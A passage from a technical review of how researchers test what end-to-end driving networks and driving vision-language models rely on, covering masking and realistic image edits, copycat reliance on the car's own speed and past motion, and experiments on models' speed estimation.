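The recordings came from California and totalled about 16 hours, or over 1.2 million frames. About 7 hours were from the company Comma.ai, 8 from Udacity and 1 from a Hyundai research centre. Filtering removed 62% of the blobs on the Comma.ai recordings and 58% on Hyundai's, so an engineer who took the unfiltered maps at face value would have been wrong about more than half of them.

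That figure depends on what counts as an effect. Step 6 tests for a drop in accuracy rather than any change in the output. If a shadow makes the network steer too far left, masking the shadow changes the steering and makes it more accurate. A filter that looks only for worse predictions would therefore delete the shadow from the map, even though an engineer would particularly want to know about it.

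Masking one region at a time can also miss cues that substitute for each other, such as the left and right lane lines, so the filter would delete both. Land and Horwood's approach would detect these cues, because the network would still steer correctly with everything hidden except the left line.

Kim and Canny describe the masking in two ways. In their introduction they set a blob's attention weights to zero, but in the detailed method they set its pixels to zero. Zeroing the attention weights removes the region after the image-processing layers have run, whereas zeroing the pixels puts a black shape into the picture, and those layers can respond to its edges. MonoDepth, the distance-estimating network that van Dijk and de Croon tested, detected a plain black triangle as an object. A network that behaves this way would still detect an obstacle where a car had been masked in black.

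### Removing one road user

A blob may cover half a van, or a van together with the kerb behind it. To find out whether a network slows down for the van, an experimenter must remove the whole van from every frame and nothing else. In *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, Li, Chan and Chen (2020) built a network for this purpose. It takes three frames covering about a second and outputs confidence scores for "Go" and "Stop", where "Stop" includes yielding to other road users and swerving around them.

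When the network predicts "Stop", the method tracks each vehicle and pedestrian through the clip. It removes one, runs the network again, and puts that road user back before removing the next. It identifies the road user whose removal gives the highest "Go" score as the cause of the stop.

Li and colleagues remove a road user from the picture using partial convolutions, a kind of layer that comes from inpainting software. These layers receive a mask along with the picture and compute their results from the unmasked pixels only, so the gap doesn't appear as a black shape. The paper calls this inpainting, although that term normally means filling a hole with plausible background and this method fills in nothing. The method also deletes the road user from a separate list of tracked objects that feeds into the decision, because the road user could otherwise still influence the network after its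 pixels were gone.

The team also removed a random road user from training clips where the driver had kept going and left the answer as "Go", since a driver who hadn't stopped for a pedestrian on the pavement would presumably also have kept going without one. They couldn't do the same for "Stop" clips, because a driver waiting behind another car at a red light wouldn't necessarily go if that car were removed.

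They tested the method on recordings of real drives in which annotators had marked what made the driver stop or swerve. A chosen box counted as correct if its overlap with the annotated box was more than half of the area the two covered together.

| Cause of the driver's reaction | Test frames | Ordinary network, object masked in the picture | Full method, no practice with missing objects | Full method, with practice |
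|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing vehicle | 311 | 36.0% | 39.9% | 49.2% |
| Crossing pedestrian | 84 | 20.2% | 27.4% | 35.7% |
| Parked vehicle | 136 | 36.8% | 31.6% | 47.1% |
| Congestion | 99 | 87.9% | 91.9% | 92.9% |

Practice helped in every situation, although for pedestrians it only raised the number of correct frames from 23 to 30. Congestion was easy for all three versions, probably because the cause is usually the car directly in front.

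These scores measure agreement with people's explanations of a human driver's behaviour, so they don't directly measure whether the method identifies what the network used. If the driver stopped for a cyclist but the network stopped because of a parked lorry, a method that correctly named the lorry would be marked wrong.

The method also always selects one object as the cause. Suppose the "Go" score is 0.10 with all road users present, 0.12 without the van and 0.11 without the pedestrian. The method selects the van, though removing it hardly changed the score and the real cause may be a red light, which is not among the candidates. Reporting the size of the change would guard against this. *DROID* (2021), an extended version of the work, redesigns the model of the driver's decisions but still identifies the object responsible from the driver's response alone.

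### Painting a different scene

Li and colleagues' method needs a network designed to accept masks. Image generators now allow similar tests on an unmodified network, because they can paint in the road that the van was hiding. They can also add things, which masking can't do.

Gagvani and colleagues automated the edits they used to study their planner's inner features. A detector lists the objects in the front camera's picture, and a vision-language model uses the list and the picture to help choose an edit from a fixed set, such as turning a green light red or moving a stop sign. An image generator then makes the edit from a written instruction. The planner runs again with the edited picture and the same past motion and intended route. The generator can also change other parts of the picture, so the team wrote its instructions to keep those changes small.

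In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out a reason before planning a path. They erased the object named in the reason and measured whether the path changed.

They used software to mark the named object in every frame and camera view where it appeared, then corrected the marks by hand. They compared three programs for erasing it. Five people rated how realistic the results looked, how completely the object and its traces were gone, and how well the rest of the picture was preserved. ObjectClear averaged 4.61 out of 5, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the other two. It can alter pixels outside the marked area, so it can also erase an object's shadow and reflections. The team discarded edits that left a clue, such as the red glow of a vanished car's tail lights, which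 left 157 erased objects for the model Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

For each one, they measured how far the planned path moved from the path planned with the original pictures, and compared this with how far it moved when the camera images were blank. If blanking the cameras moves a model's path by 4 metres on average and erasing the named object moves it by 1 metre, the relative response is 25%. This allows models that react strongly to everything to be compared with models that react weakly. However, a low percentage can also mean that the model's path moves unusually far when its cameras go blank.

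Manalu and colleagues conclude that the written reasons are only weakly coupled to the driving. In a companion test, they changed the meaning of the written reason without altering the pictures, and the path moved little compared with blanking the cameras. So a written reason that mentions a pedestrian is weak evidence that the pedestrian controls the path.

Their image test keeps the record of the car's past motion fixed, which isolates the change in the picture but can mask its effect. Suppose the car has already slowed from 10 to 6 metres per second for a pedestrian. Editing the pedestrian out of the picture leaves a record that still shows the car braking. If the model's new path still has the car slowing down, the model may never have used the pedestrian, or it may be continuing the braking that the pedestrian caused. Choosing moments before the car begins to react would help to separate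 the two explanations. A simulator could instead replay the whole approach without the pedestrian, but the car would then arrive at a different speed and place, so the two inputs would differ in more than the pedestrian.

### Edits that should and shouldn't matter

Edits that should change the driving are more informative when paired with edits that should not. In *SparseWAM*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both kinds to test a planner that forecasts how the scene will develop and plans its path from the forecast. The planner compresses each frame into 16 groups of numbers. The researchers removed the car in front or inserted a pedestrian, which should affect the path, and changed the weather and lighting in ways that did not alter the correct driving decision.

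The compressed description changed strongly after the first kind of edit and comparatively little after the second. Turning day into night alters nearly every pixel, while a pedestrian occupies a small part of the picture, so the size of the altered area can't explain the difference. But this result concerns the planner's internal description of the scene, and a change there may not change the driving. In Gagvani and colleagues' planner, features that responded to an edit were only slightly more likely than chance to change the braking in the matching direction. Measuring the path before and after the same edits would show whether Yang and colleagues' planner also drives differently.

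*Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation* (2026) measures planned paths on generated video that has been edited. The edits change the scene's layout so that another vehicle cuts in, change how a vehicle moves between fixed start and end points, or replace an object with one that looks different but has the same position and motion. All three kinds of edit substantially worsened the planning.

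The edited scenes were compared with unedited scenes from the same generator, so flaws common to all generated video can't explain the decline. But some edits reveal more about cues than others. A vehicle cutting in makes driving harder, so even a planner that used all the right cues would be expected to collide more often. Changing only an object's appearance tests cues more directly, because the human driver's recorded path is usually still a good one to follow. If a planner makes larger errors when a car in the same place looks different, its path must depend partly on the car's appearance.

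All of these tests depend on the edits succeeding. *TrafficImag* (2026), a benchmark for editing roadside traffic scenes, reports that the generator GPT Image 2 succeeded in 90.0% of vehicle removals but only 76.7% of insertions. The other generators showed a similar gap. Removal mostly requires filling in a small area, whereas an inserted vehicle needs the right lane, heading, size, lighting and contact with the ground.

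This difference can distort an experiment. Suppose a planner slows by 1 metre per second whenever a car is successfully inserted, speeds up by the same amount whenever one is successfully removed, and ignores failed edits. Its average response would be about 0.77 metres per second for insertions and 0.90 for removals, so it would wrongly appear more sensitive to cars disappearing than to cars appearing. Checking the edits by hand, as Manalu and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

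Editing video is even harder because the new content has to match from frame to frame. In *TrafficImag*'s test of video generators, the best one made the requested change in 55.0% of cases. If the painted-in road flickers, the edit also adds temporal variance, which the Berkeley team suggested their network uses as a cue to control the throttle.

### What each change holds constant

| Change to the picture | What it alters | What it holds constant | What else could cause a response |
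|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting a region | Its position relative to the rest | The contents of both parts, apart from what the shift covers or exposes | Broken lines where the two parts meet |
| Masking a region | Its contents | Everything outside it | The edges of the black shape |
| Removing a road user inside the network | One road user, in every frame | The other road users and the background | Missing background, if the network had no practice with gaps |
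| Realistic editing | One object, often with its shadow and reflections | The rest of the scene, as far as the generator preserves it, and the record of past motion | Generator errors, or a motion record that contradicts the new scene |

Shifting the van shows whether the steering depends on its position, while removing it shows whether the network would have driven differently on an empty road. A network that used parked vehicles only to find the edge of the road might steer differently when the van is shifted but keep the same speed when it is removed.

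Using two methods on the same scene can also help explain a response. If masking the van changes the path but realistically removing it doesn't, the network was probably reacting to the black shape. If removing the van changes the path but masking it doesn't, the black shape may have had the same effect as the van because the network responds to something dark on the road, whether or not it looks like a van.

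## Is the network reading the road or repeating what the car already does?

A car's speed and steering change slowly, so their present values are good predictions of their values a moment later. The Berkeley cars acted on predictions for about a third of a second ahead. Suppose a car holds a steady speed for nine minutes of a ten-minute drive and spends the other minute speeding up or slowing down at 1.5 metres per second squared. During that minute, its speed changes by 0.5 metres per second over each third of a second. A network that always predicts the present speed is therefore wrong by only 0.05 metres per second on average over the whole drive.

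The copycat shortcut is to repeat what the car is already doing. It works on recordings because the human driver makes every change and the network only has to follow a third of a second later. When the network drives, no human makes those changes. At a red light, the car's speed is zero, so the network keeps outputting zero and the car stays stopped after the light turns green. On a straight road, the network holds the wheel straight and drives off the road at the first bend.

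Withholding the speed doesn't rule out the shortcut, since two frames of video are enough to show how the car is moving.

### More input, worse driving

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera whose view includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on this video can learn to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings almost perfectly. On the road it never brakes, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

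To test whether this happens in practice, they gave networks the previous action as an extra input in simple simulated tasks, including a hopping robot and the video game Pong. In the games, they showed the previous action as a number on the screen. Control networks with the same design learned from the same demonstrations, but with random noise in place of the previous action or, in the games, with the original screen without the number.

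Networks that received the previous action as input and controls that did not both predicted the demonstrator's held-out actions with very little error. When they had to perform the task themselves, the networks that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the controls, or never matched them. In Pong, the network that received the previous action predicted the demonstrator's moves better than the control did but played worse.

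De Haan and colleagues also reproduce a driving result from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks on overhead views from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, with and without a record of the car's past positions:

| Input | Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

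Collision counts varied widely (the standard deviation was 5.72 with past positions and 2.55 without), but the network that did worse on recordings did better on all three driving measures.

These comparisons show that extra information did harm, but they don't show directly that the networks were copying. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) measured copying in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, where they trained networks to control six simulated robots from two successive readings of the joint positions. The readings left out the joints' velocities, so a network needed both readings to work out how the robot was moving, but the pair also revealed the previous action.

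They then trained a separate small network to predict each action from only the nine before it. If the cloned networks were copying their earlier actions, their actions should be easier to predict this way than the demonstrator's, and they were for all six robots. For the hopping robot, the average squared error was 0.0086 on the demonstrator's actions and 0.0011 on the clone's. The more predictable a robot's clones were relative to the demonstrator, the smaller the share of the demonstrator's reward they tended to earn. One walking robot fell over because its right knee kept repeating its last movement and never bent, and some clones controlling a running robot never started to move.

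### The stopped car that stays stopped

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, Santana and colleagues found that a driving network can fail to get a stationary car moving, which they called the inertia problem. Their networks drove in the driving simulator CARLA and received one image, the car's speed as a number, and a navigation command such as "take the next right". A single image doesn't show how fast the car is moving, so the network needed the speed input to decide whether to speed up or brake.

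The speed input also made it easy for the network to copy what the car was already doing. If a recording contains a 30-second stop at ten frames a second, the car is stationary for about 300 frames, and the driver presses the throttle only in the last one. The rule "no throttle at zero speed" is right for all the others.

The researchers trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and let each one drive. They counted the runs that failed because the car had stood still, with no attempt to use the throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data. More hours of ordinary driving apparently strengthened the link between low speed and no throttle faster than they added examples of what makes a stopped car start again.

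This count would also include cars that stand still because the network has missed a green light or mistaken a shadow for an obstacle. Giving the network a false speed while the car is stopped would distinguish these cases from those caused by the speed input. If the network applied the throttle as soon as the speed input changed from 0 to 2 metres per second, with the same image, the zero speed input must have been keeping the car stopped.

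### Falsifying the speed and blanking the cameras

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) altered the inputs to a planner called VAD in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* VAD plans a path for the next three seconds using images from cameras around the car and the car's ego state, which includes its speed. They tested it in open loop on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives. In one set of tests, they degraded or blanked all the images and left the ego state unchanged. In the other, they left the images unchanged and either multiplied the speed given to the planner by a factor or set it to 100 metres per second.

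They measured the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's, how often the path hit another road user, and how often it crossed the edge of the road. They also scored how well VAD detected objects.

| Change to the input | Distance from the driver's path | Collisions | Road edge crossed | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% | 45.5 |
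| Snow added to images | 0.45 m | 0.32% | 2.82% | 36.1 |
| Fog added | 0.45 m | 0.30% | 2.78% | 34.3 |
| Glare added | 0.44 m | 0.26% | 2.63% | 41.7 |
| Rain added | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 2.89% | 29.1 |
| Images blank | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% | 0.0 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% | 45.5 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% | 45.5 |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% | 45.5 |
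| Speed set to 100 m/s | 208 m | 9.38% | 27.0% | 45.5 |

When given blank images, VAD detected nothing, but its planned path moved only 9 centimetres further from the driver's on average. Halving the speed input moved it by nearly 3 metres, although VAD still detected objects as well as before. The effect was roughly proportional to the change in speed. Raising the speed by half had as large an effect as halving it, and setting it to zero had about twice the effect. When given a speed of 100 metres per second (360 kilometres per hour), VAD planned paths hundreds of metres long through city streets.

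A good planner could also respond strongly to speed, because a car going half as fast would cover less ground in three seconds and the human driver's path would no longer be the right answer. The evidence for a shortcut comes from the two sets of tests together, because a planner that used speed sensibly would also have needed the images.

Li and colleagues say that blanking the images left planning largely unaffected, which is true of the distance measure but less true of the others. Collisions rose by more than half and crossings of the road edge by half. VAD therefore did use the images, but they mattered in too few scenes to change an average much. The road-edge measure has a weakness too. It improved when the speed was zero, because a car that doesn't move can't leave the road.

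To test how well the ego state alone could predict the driver's path, the team trained a small network on only the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle (its heading) and a driving command, with no camera input. Its paths were off by 0.35 metres on average, slightly less than VAD's, and its collision rate was 0.37%. A rule of driving straight ahead at the current speed was off by 0.83 metres, less than the 1.25 metres for VAD without any ego state.

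Much of this is because 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving. Images matter more in turns. When the team added a map-reading task to its own camera-only planner, collisions fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight stretches. The overall score got worse because straight stretches make up most of the average. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) concludes from these results that a low open-loop error is weak evidence that a planner reasons over the scene.

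### Steering towards a supplied point

A planner can also use its route instructions as a shortcut. Many networks that drive in CARLA receive target points, which are map positions in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. The human or program that produced the training drives always passed through these points. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) suspected that networks were steering straight at the target points.

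One version of the TransFuser network was trained with target points and another with plain commands such as "turn right", which don't give the lane's position. The version with points completed 84% of its routes on average and never strayed from them, while the version with commands completed 56% and strayed 0.86 times per kilometre.

They then forced the car out of its lane. When given target points, the network planned a path that bent towards the nearest one, which brought the car back to the centre of the lane. This shortcut helps when the point is close. But when the next point lay beyond a turn, the path went straight towards it, cutting the corner and entering the oncoming lane.

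TransFuser also outputs a map of the road around the car, and in one of these failures the map was fairly accurate but the path did not follow it. The researchers suspected the cause was a step that averages image features over the whole scene, which discards where things are. Replacing it with an attention mechanism that preserves their positions raised route completion to 93% and cut collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding shifted and rotated camera views, much as NVIDIA did in 2016, cut these collisions to 0.10 per kilometre.

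### Best on recordings, worst on the road

*Real World Application of Event-based End to End Autonomous Driving* (Chen, 2020), a student project at MIT, tested the shortcut's central prediction on a full-sized car. An event camera reports when each pixel's brightness changes instead of taking pictures, so its output mostly shows moving edges. This makes it a good sensor for the car's own motion.

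Chen compared three networks. PilotNet used an ordinary camera, an earlier network by Maqueda and colleagues used an event camera, and a new network used both. The networks were trained on an hour of driving around Boston and then on two minutes of driving on rural roads near the test site. Each then drove for about three minutes on roads that were not in its training data. The autonomy score subtracts six seconds for each time the human had to intervene.

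| Network | Camera | Variation in steering explained on rural recordings | Autonomy on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| PilotNet | Ordinary | 71% | 66% |
| Chen's network | Both | 76% | 45% |
| Maqueda and colleagues' network | Event | 82% | 0% |

The ranking on the road is the reverse of the ranking on recordings. The scores correspond to roughly 10, 16 and 30 interventions over three minutes. Chen concludes that the event-based networks predicted the car's current motion, not the steering it needed next.

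Chen had expected this and tried to prevent it in the new network by cropping the picture to the road and removing the record of whether each pixel had brightened or darkened, because that record helps show the direction of motion. Either change alone reduced the variation that Maqueda and colleagues' network explained from 82% to about 57%, as expected if its accuracy depended on motion cues. But both changes also remove other information, and the event camera captured little when the car moved slowly. The test was short and covered one site, so the ranking supports Chen's explanation but doesn't rule out others.

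### The Berkeley steering result again

The same explanation fits the Berkeley network, whose steering reversed when the frames were reversed. A network that estimated the car's current turn from optic flow and output it as its prediction would also steer the wrong way on reversed clips and more sharply on faster ones.

The Berkeley team used only clips of steady driving, in which the correct output is the car's current steering. A network that copies the current steering and one that detects the path ahead therefore give the same output. The result doesn't show whether the network used the direction of motion to determine where the road went or only how the car was already steering.

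The group's earlier two-frame network followed a winding path mostly without correction, which it could not have done if it had only copied what the car was already doing. No comparable result is available for the ten-frame network in the reversal test.

The geometry of optic flow may provide a way to separate the two uses. Turning shifts the image nearly uniformly, so that shift contains information about how the car is turning but not about the layout of the road. Information about the layout comes from the car's forward motion, which shifts near and far points differently.

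An experimenter could therefore take a clip of straight driving and add the shift of a right turn, which was about 8.7 pixels to the left per frame in the earlier example. The experimenter would leave the last of the ten frames in place and move each earlier frame further to the right, up to about 79 pixels for the oldest. All ten frames would need the same crop to hide the empty edges. The last frame would still show a straight path, and the differences between near and far points would stay almost the same.

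The moments just before and after a bend would provide a second test, with no altered video at all:

| Clip | Network copies the present turn | Network sees the path ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Straight driving with an added shift to the left | Steers right | Steers straight, or slightly left to correct |
| Straight driving, bend to the right begins after the last frame | Steers straight | Starts to steer right |
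| Right-hand bend, path straightens after the last frame | Keeps steering right | Straightens |

A mixed result would also show how much of the steering is copying. For example, if a real right turn gave a steering value of 0.30 and the shifted clip gave 0.24, copying would account for about 80% of the steering in that turn.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to randomly hide parts of the older reading from the network during training. In Wen and colleagues' tests, this did worse than ordinary cloning on most of the robots, because the older reading also contains information the network needs.

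Their own method removes only the information about the previous action that doesn't help predict the next one. One part of the network turns the readings into features, and another turns the features into an action. An opponent network is trained to recover the previous action from the features, while the first part is trained to make this hard. The opponent also receives the correct next action, which already gives it whatever the two actions have in common, so the first part isn't penalized for keeping that information in the features.

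Training with the opponent and a further penalty on passing unnecessary information raised the hopping robot's reward from 293 to 1,086 and the walking robot's from 592 to 1,296, compared with 1,780 and 2,428 for the demonstrators. For the hopping robot, the opponent alone more than doubled the reward but made the error on recorded actions about ten times larger, so choosing the network with the lowest error would have meant rejecting the better one. But the method did not significantly improve the reward when the input was images, which driving networks receive.

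Another approach is to collect examples in which copying gives the wrong answer. In DAgger, the learner acts and an expert supplies the correct action for each situation it gets into. With 1,000 of these corrections, the walking robot scored 2,170. The Berkeley team similarly collected examples when a person took over from a network that was going wrong, because the right steering then differs from the current steering.

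De Haan and colleagues reduced the number of questions the expert has to answer. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs switched off, then searched for the subset that performed best, either by asking the expert about situations where different subsets led to different actions or by letting the network act and recording its reward. This search identifies which inputs are safe to use, but it only works if the inputs can be switched off separately, and a camera image isn't already divided into separate causes.

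Codevilla and colleagues added a second output to an image-based driving network that estimates the car's speed from the picture alone. Training then favours image features related to speed, such as free space ahead and the state of traffic lights, and the network depends less on the speed it is given as input. In a town and weather it had not trained on, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. The gain in regular traffic is no larger than the variation between runs, and some cars still got stuck.

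*GABRIL* (2025) guides the network's learning with recordings of where people looked. It reports that this also improves OREO, an earlier remedy that hides all the pixels of a randomly chosen object during training.

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) changed the planner's structure in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*. One branch of their planner, AdaptiveAD, plans from the images without the ego state, a second plans with it, and a third part combines the two. They repeated the speed falsification on VAD and on their own planner, and also ran it in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a set of simulated drives where a higher driving score is better.

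| Supplied speed | VAD, distance from driver's path | AdaptiveAD, distance from driver's path | VAD, driving score | AdaptiveAD, driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 m | 0.47 m | 44.35 | 49.47 |
| Zero | 5.54 m | 4.08 m | 14.63 | 19.91 |
| Halved | 3.05 m | 2.41 m | 41.22 | 45.81 |
| Raised by half | 3.22 m | 2.74 m | 22.78 | 29.88 |
| 100 m/s | 14.93 m | 5.06 m | 6.14 | 9.42 |

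Tang and colleagues describe their planner as markedly more resilient. It did better than VAD in every row, but it also started from a better score. At a supplied speed of zero, its distance from the driver's path grew 8.7 times, compared with 9.1 times for VAD, so it relied on the supplied speed almost as much. The clearest gain came at 100 metres per second, a speed that no car in the recordings reached. Halving the speed and raising it by half moved the path about equally far in the open-loop tests, but only the overstated speed seriously worsened the driving in the closed-loop tests.

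### Current planners

The shortcut persists in much larger models. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, which writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. On 120 recorded clips, they removed one input at a time and measured how far the planned path moved. Removing the record of the car's past motion changed the distance travelled along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The gap was much smaller for sideways movement, so past motion dominated the model's speed far more than its steering.

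Some of the effect may be a reaction to the missing history being an unusual input. The team's other tests avoid this problem by changing only the scene. In CARLA, they built pairs of scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. With the obstacle present, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. A linear probe on the model's internal image features detected whether the obstacle was there with near-perfect accuracy, so the information had reached the model.

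In a closed-loop test of 24 reconstructed drives, a car ahead stopped and the model had to brake to avoid it. The model responded to the stopped car, slowing by about 2 metres per second compared with drives where the other car kept going, but too weakly to avoid hitting it in 13 of the 24.

To find out whether the model could brake properly, Cercola and colleagues left its parameters unchanged and altered the path as it was being generated. Alpamayo-1.5 starts from random noise and refines it into a path in small steps. At each step, the researchers nudged the path towards stopping short of the obstacle. When they used the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that ran into it fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and collisions in closed loop fell from 13 to zero.

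A real car cannot supply such an exact position. When the team estimated the position from the model's own image features, the share of paths that hit the obstacle at new sites in CARLA fell from 65.0% to 11.7%. The same estimates failed on images from the other simulator. After retraining on those images, they still did not reliably distinguish a stopped car from a moving one, the distinction that matters for braking. All the obstacles were simulated, because recordings of a driver heading for a stationary obstacle at speed are rare.

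The researchers also tested two other models. One of them, Senna, chooses between actions such as keeping speed and stopping. It chose to slow or stop in 12% of cases whether or not there was a stopped vehicle ahead, but its choices changed with the speed in its input.

VaVAM receives video but no ego state, so it isn't given the car's speed as a number. When the team replaced the video with a single repeated frame, which is what a stationary camera would record, the model planned to barely move, and its paths became too short to reach the obstacle. The team used this result to show that a score based on collisions can mislead. It also suggests that VaVAM estimates the car's speed from the video and continues it, and that leaving out the number did not remove the shortcut.

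## Do driving models built on language models use motion?

Planners such as VAD and Alpamayo-1.5 depend heavily on the car's recorded motion when they receive it as numbers. Without the numbers, a model has to work out the car's speed from the video. In *Speed in the Blind Spot*, Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026) tested whether VLMs of the kind that driving systems build on can do this. They showed each model recordings from nuScenes and asked for three speeds:

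- the speed of another vehicle, marked with a green box
- the current speed of the car carrying the camera
- the speed that car should drive at next, which they compared with its recorded speed three seconds later

The models chose among "stopped" (below 1.8 km/h), "slow" (up to 18 km/h) and "moderate" (anything faster). In a separate run, they gave the speed in km/h. They received either the current frame alone or five frames taken half a second apart, ending with the current one. The main test covered ten open models without special training for driving, nine of which accept more than one frame.

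In most clips the camera car moves at moderate speed, so a model that always answered "moderate" would have a misleadingly high accuracy. The team therefore used macro-F1, which scores each of the three classes on its misses and false alarms, then averages the scores with equal weight. Random guessing scores 33.3%. For the car's current speed, always answering "moderate" would be right 56% of the time but would have a macro-F1 of only 23.9%.

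### One frame or five

A single frame shows no motion apart from blur, so a model that uses motion should do better with five frames. The models did not consistently improve with the extra frames. On current speed, Cosmos-Reason2 rose from 22.9% to 36.2%, Qwen3-VL hardly changed (40.4% to 40.9%) and InternVL2 fell from 23.2% to 13.8%. The best scores by any model were 43.3% for the other vehicle (from a single frame), 44.9% for current speed and 55.1% for future speed.

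The answers in km/h were barely better than giving the same number for every clip:

| Speed to estimate | Best model's average error | Same answer for every clip | Repeating the true current speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other vehicle | 10.5 km/h | 11.7 km/h | Not applicable |
| Camera car now | 10.2 km/h | 10.5 km/h | Not applicable |
| Camera car in three seconds | 10.6 km/h | 10.7 km/h | 4.1 km/h |

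Assuming that the car would keep its current speed gave better predictions of future speed than any of the models. This rule had the advantage of using the measured current speed, which the models had to estimate. Much of their error may therefore come from not knowing how fast the car was already going.

Some answers from the same model also contradicted each other. In 15.6% of five-frame cases, a model chose "stopped" in one run and gave a speed of at least 18 km/h in the other, or chose "moderate" and gave a speed below 1.8 km/h.

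Estimating another vehicle's speed is harder than estimating the camera car's, because the two motions combine in the picture. A van ahead stays the same size if it keeps pace with the camera car or if both are parked. A model can only tell these cases apart by also using the motion of the road and buildings. Losing track of the vehicle from frame to frame was probably not the main difficulty, since the average score fell by 0.6 percentage points when Winter and colleagues drew the green box in all five frames instead of only the last.

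### Shuffling the earlier frames

The team then shuffled the four earlier frames but left the current one in place. In most cases, the six models they tested this way scored about the same as before. They repeated the test on Qwen3-VL after fine-tuning it on about 20,000 nuScenes samples labeled with the correct speed class. They also trained linear probes to read the speed class from the model's internal activity.

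| Speed to estimate | Qwen3-VL | Answers, ordered | Answers, shuffled | Probe, ordered | Probe, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | As released | 40.9% | 40.1% | 77.3% | 76.5% |
| Current | Fine-tuned | 89.5% | 86.4% | 89.0% | 83.6% |
| Future | As released | 51.4% | 51.3% | 66.5% | 61.5% |
| Future | Fine-tuned | 72.4% | 72.2% | 71.0% | 69.2% |

Fine-tuning more than doubled the model's score on current speed, and shuffling the frames then lowered that score by 3.1 points, compared with 0.8 before fine-tuning. The model had started to use frame order, but only a little. Its score on future speed rose by 21 points, but shuffling still barely lowered it.

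One of these figures, the 66.5% for the released model's probe on future speed with ordered frames, is uncertain because the paper's other tables give 61.8%. If 66.5% is correct, shuffling lowers the probe's score by 5 points before fine-tuning and 1.8 after, so fine-tuning would have made the model's internal record of future speed less dependent on frame order. If 61.8% is correct, the drop before fine-tuning is only 0.3 points, and fine-tuning would have made that record more dependent on order.

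The team fairly describes the models as treating the video as a "bag of frames", but the models may still use motion. If the car moves 5 metres between frames, the five frames come from 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres along the road. The current frame is then 12.5 metres ahead of the average position of the other four, whatever order they come in. A model that compared the current frame with the earlier ones as a group could therefore estimate the speed from shuffled input.

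The probes suggest that the models do something like this. Across the six models, going from one frame to five raised the probe's score on current speed by 13 to 23 points, so the extra frames added information about speed. For Qwen3-VL, nearly all of this gain remained when the frames were shuffled.

The Berkeley network's throttle behaved in the same way. Its steering did depend on order, but none of the three questions to the VLMs concerns turning. The two experiments differ in other ways too:

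| | Berkeley network | *Speed in the Blind Spot* |
|---|---|---|
| What the model learned | To output a driver's steering and throttle | General image and language tasks, with fine-tuning on speed in some tests |
| Frames shuffled | All ten | The four earlier frames of five |
| Time between frames | About 0.03 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Output measured | Steering and throttle | Answers about speed |
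| Effect of shuffling | Steering falls to about zero, throttle barely changes | Answers barely change |

Motion looks smooth only when frames are close together in time. At 36 km/h, a car covers 5 metres in the half second between nuScenes frames. With the 500-pixel focal length of the earlier examples, a point 10 metres away and 100 pixels off centre would move another 100 pixels outwards. For the model car, the same point moved 1 pixel per frame. A filter that detects small local shifts would be of little use on the nuScenes frames, so a VLM has to recognise the same object in two quite different views.

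A closer match to the Berkeley test would be to show a VLM frames a thirtieth of a second apart, ask which way the car is turning, and then ask again with the frames in reverse order. If the answer switched from "right" to "left", the model would be using the direction of motion.

### Telling the model its speed

In another test, Winter and colleagues wrote the car's current speed into the question. To answer the question about current speed, a model then only had to read the number and compare it with the class limits. Every model improved, and Qwen3-VL reached 82.0% with five frames. On future speed, InternVL2.5 did best with the hint, at 73.0%.

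They then replaced the number with one from a wrong class, for instance telling a model that a stationary car was doing 30 km/h. The median score of six models fell to 11% for current speed and 19% for future speed, well below the 33.3% expected from guessing. Confusion alone would have lowered the scores only towards the guessing level, so the models must often have followed the false number, which always gives a wrong answer about current speed.

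Some trust in the stated speed is reasonable, because a speedometer is normally more accurate than an estimate from five pictures, and the question presented the speed as a fact. But five nearly identical frames are strong evidence that a car is not doing 30 km/h, and the models usually follow the text despite such evidence.

Giving the models a speed for the camera car also affected their estimates of the other vehicle's speed much more than it should have. Without that number, their single-frame estimates correlated weakly with both the other vehicle's real speed (0.27) and the camera car's (0.29). With five frames and the correct number, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.84, so the estimates for the other vehicle mostly followed the camera car's speed.

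### Taking the picture away

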